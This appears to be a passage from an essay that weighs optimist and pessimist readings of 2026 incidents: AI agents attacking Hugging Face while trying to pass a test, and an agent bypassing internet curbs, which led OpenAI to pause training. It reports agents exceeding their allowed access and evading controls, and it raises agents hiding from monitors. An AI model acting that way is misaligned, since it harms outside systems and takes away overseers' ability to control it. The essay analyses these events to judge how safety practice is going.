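An optimist can point out that no reported incident killed anyone, that Hugging Face contained the worst one, and that OpenAI then changed its monitoring, training and rules for stopping a test. People who expect warning shots predicted roughly this. Some alarms were also false. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority had outages in November, the US homeland security secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators traced the outages to a software bug, a router installation and a shortage of network capacity.

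A pessimist can reply that the harm stayed small because the agents had such limited goals. They were trying to pass a test, and many stopped when their runs ended. Agents with longer-lasting goals and the same access could have done far more harm in the nine days before OpenAI knew who had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also had to pause again about three weeks after restarting its largest training run, despite spending the summer strengthening its safeguards.

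Developers have shown that they can correct faults and will sometimes give up money to do it, but they haven't shown that they can reliably find a serious problem before it reaches other people's computers.

OpenAI's response in September gives some reason for hope. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) dates the incident to 20 September, and an 11-day pause ending on 1 October would have begun the same day. In July, OpenAI had needed more than a week to respond. But a single agent with limited internet access is an easier case than hundreds of agents working together, and OpenAI's monitors have not yet had to catch a more capable group of agents that is trying to hide from them.
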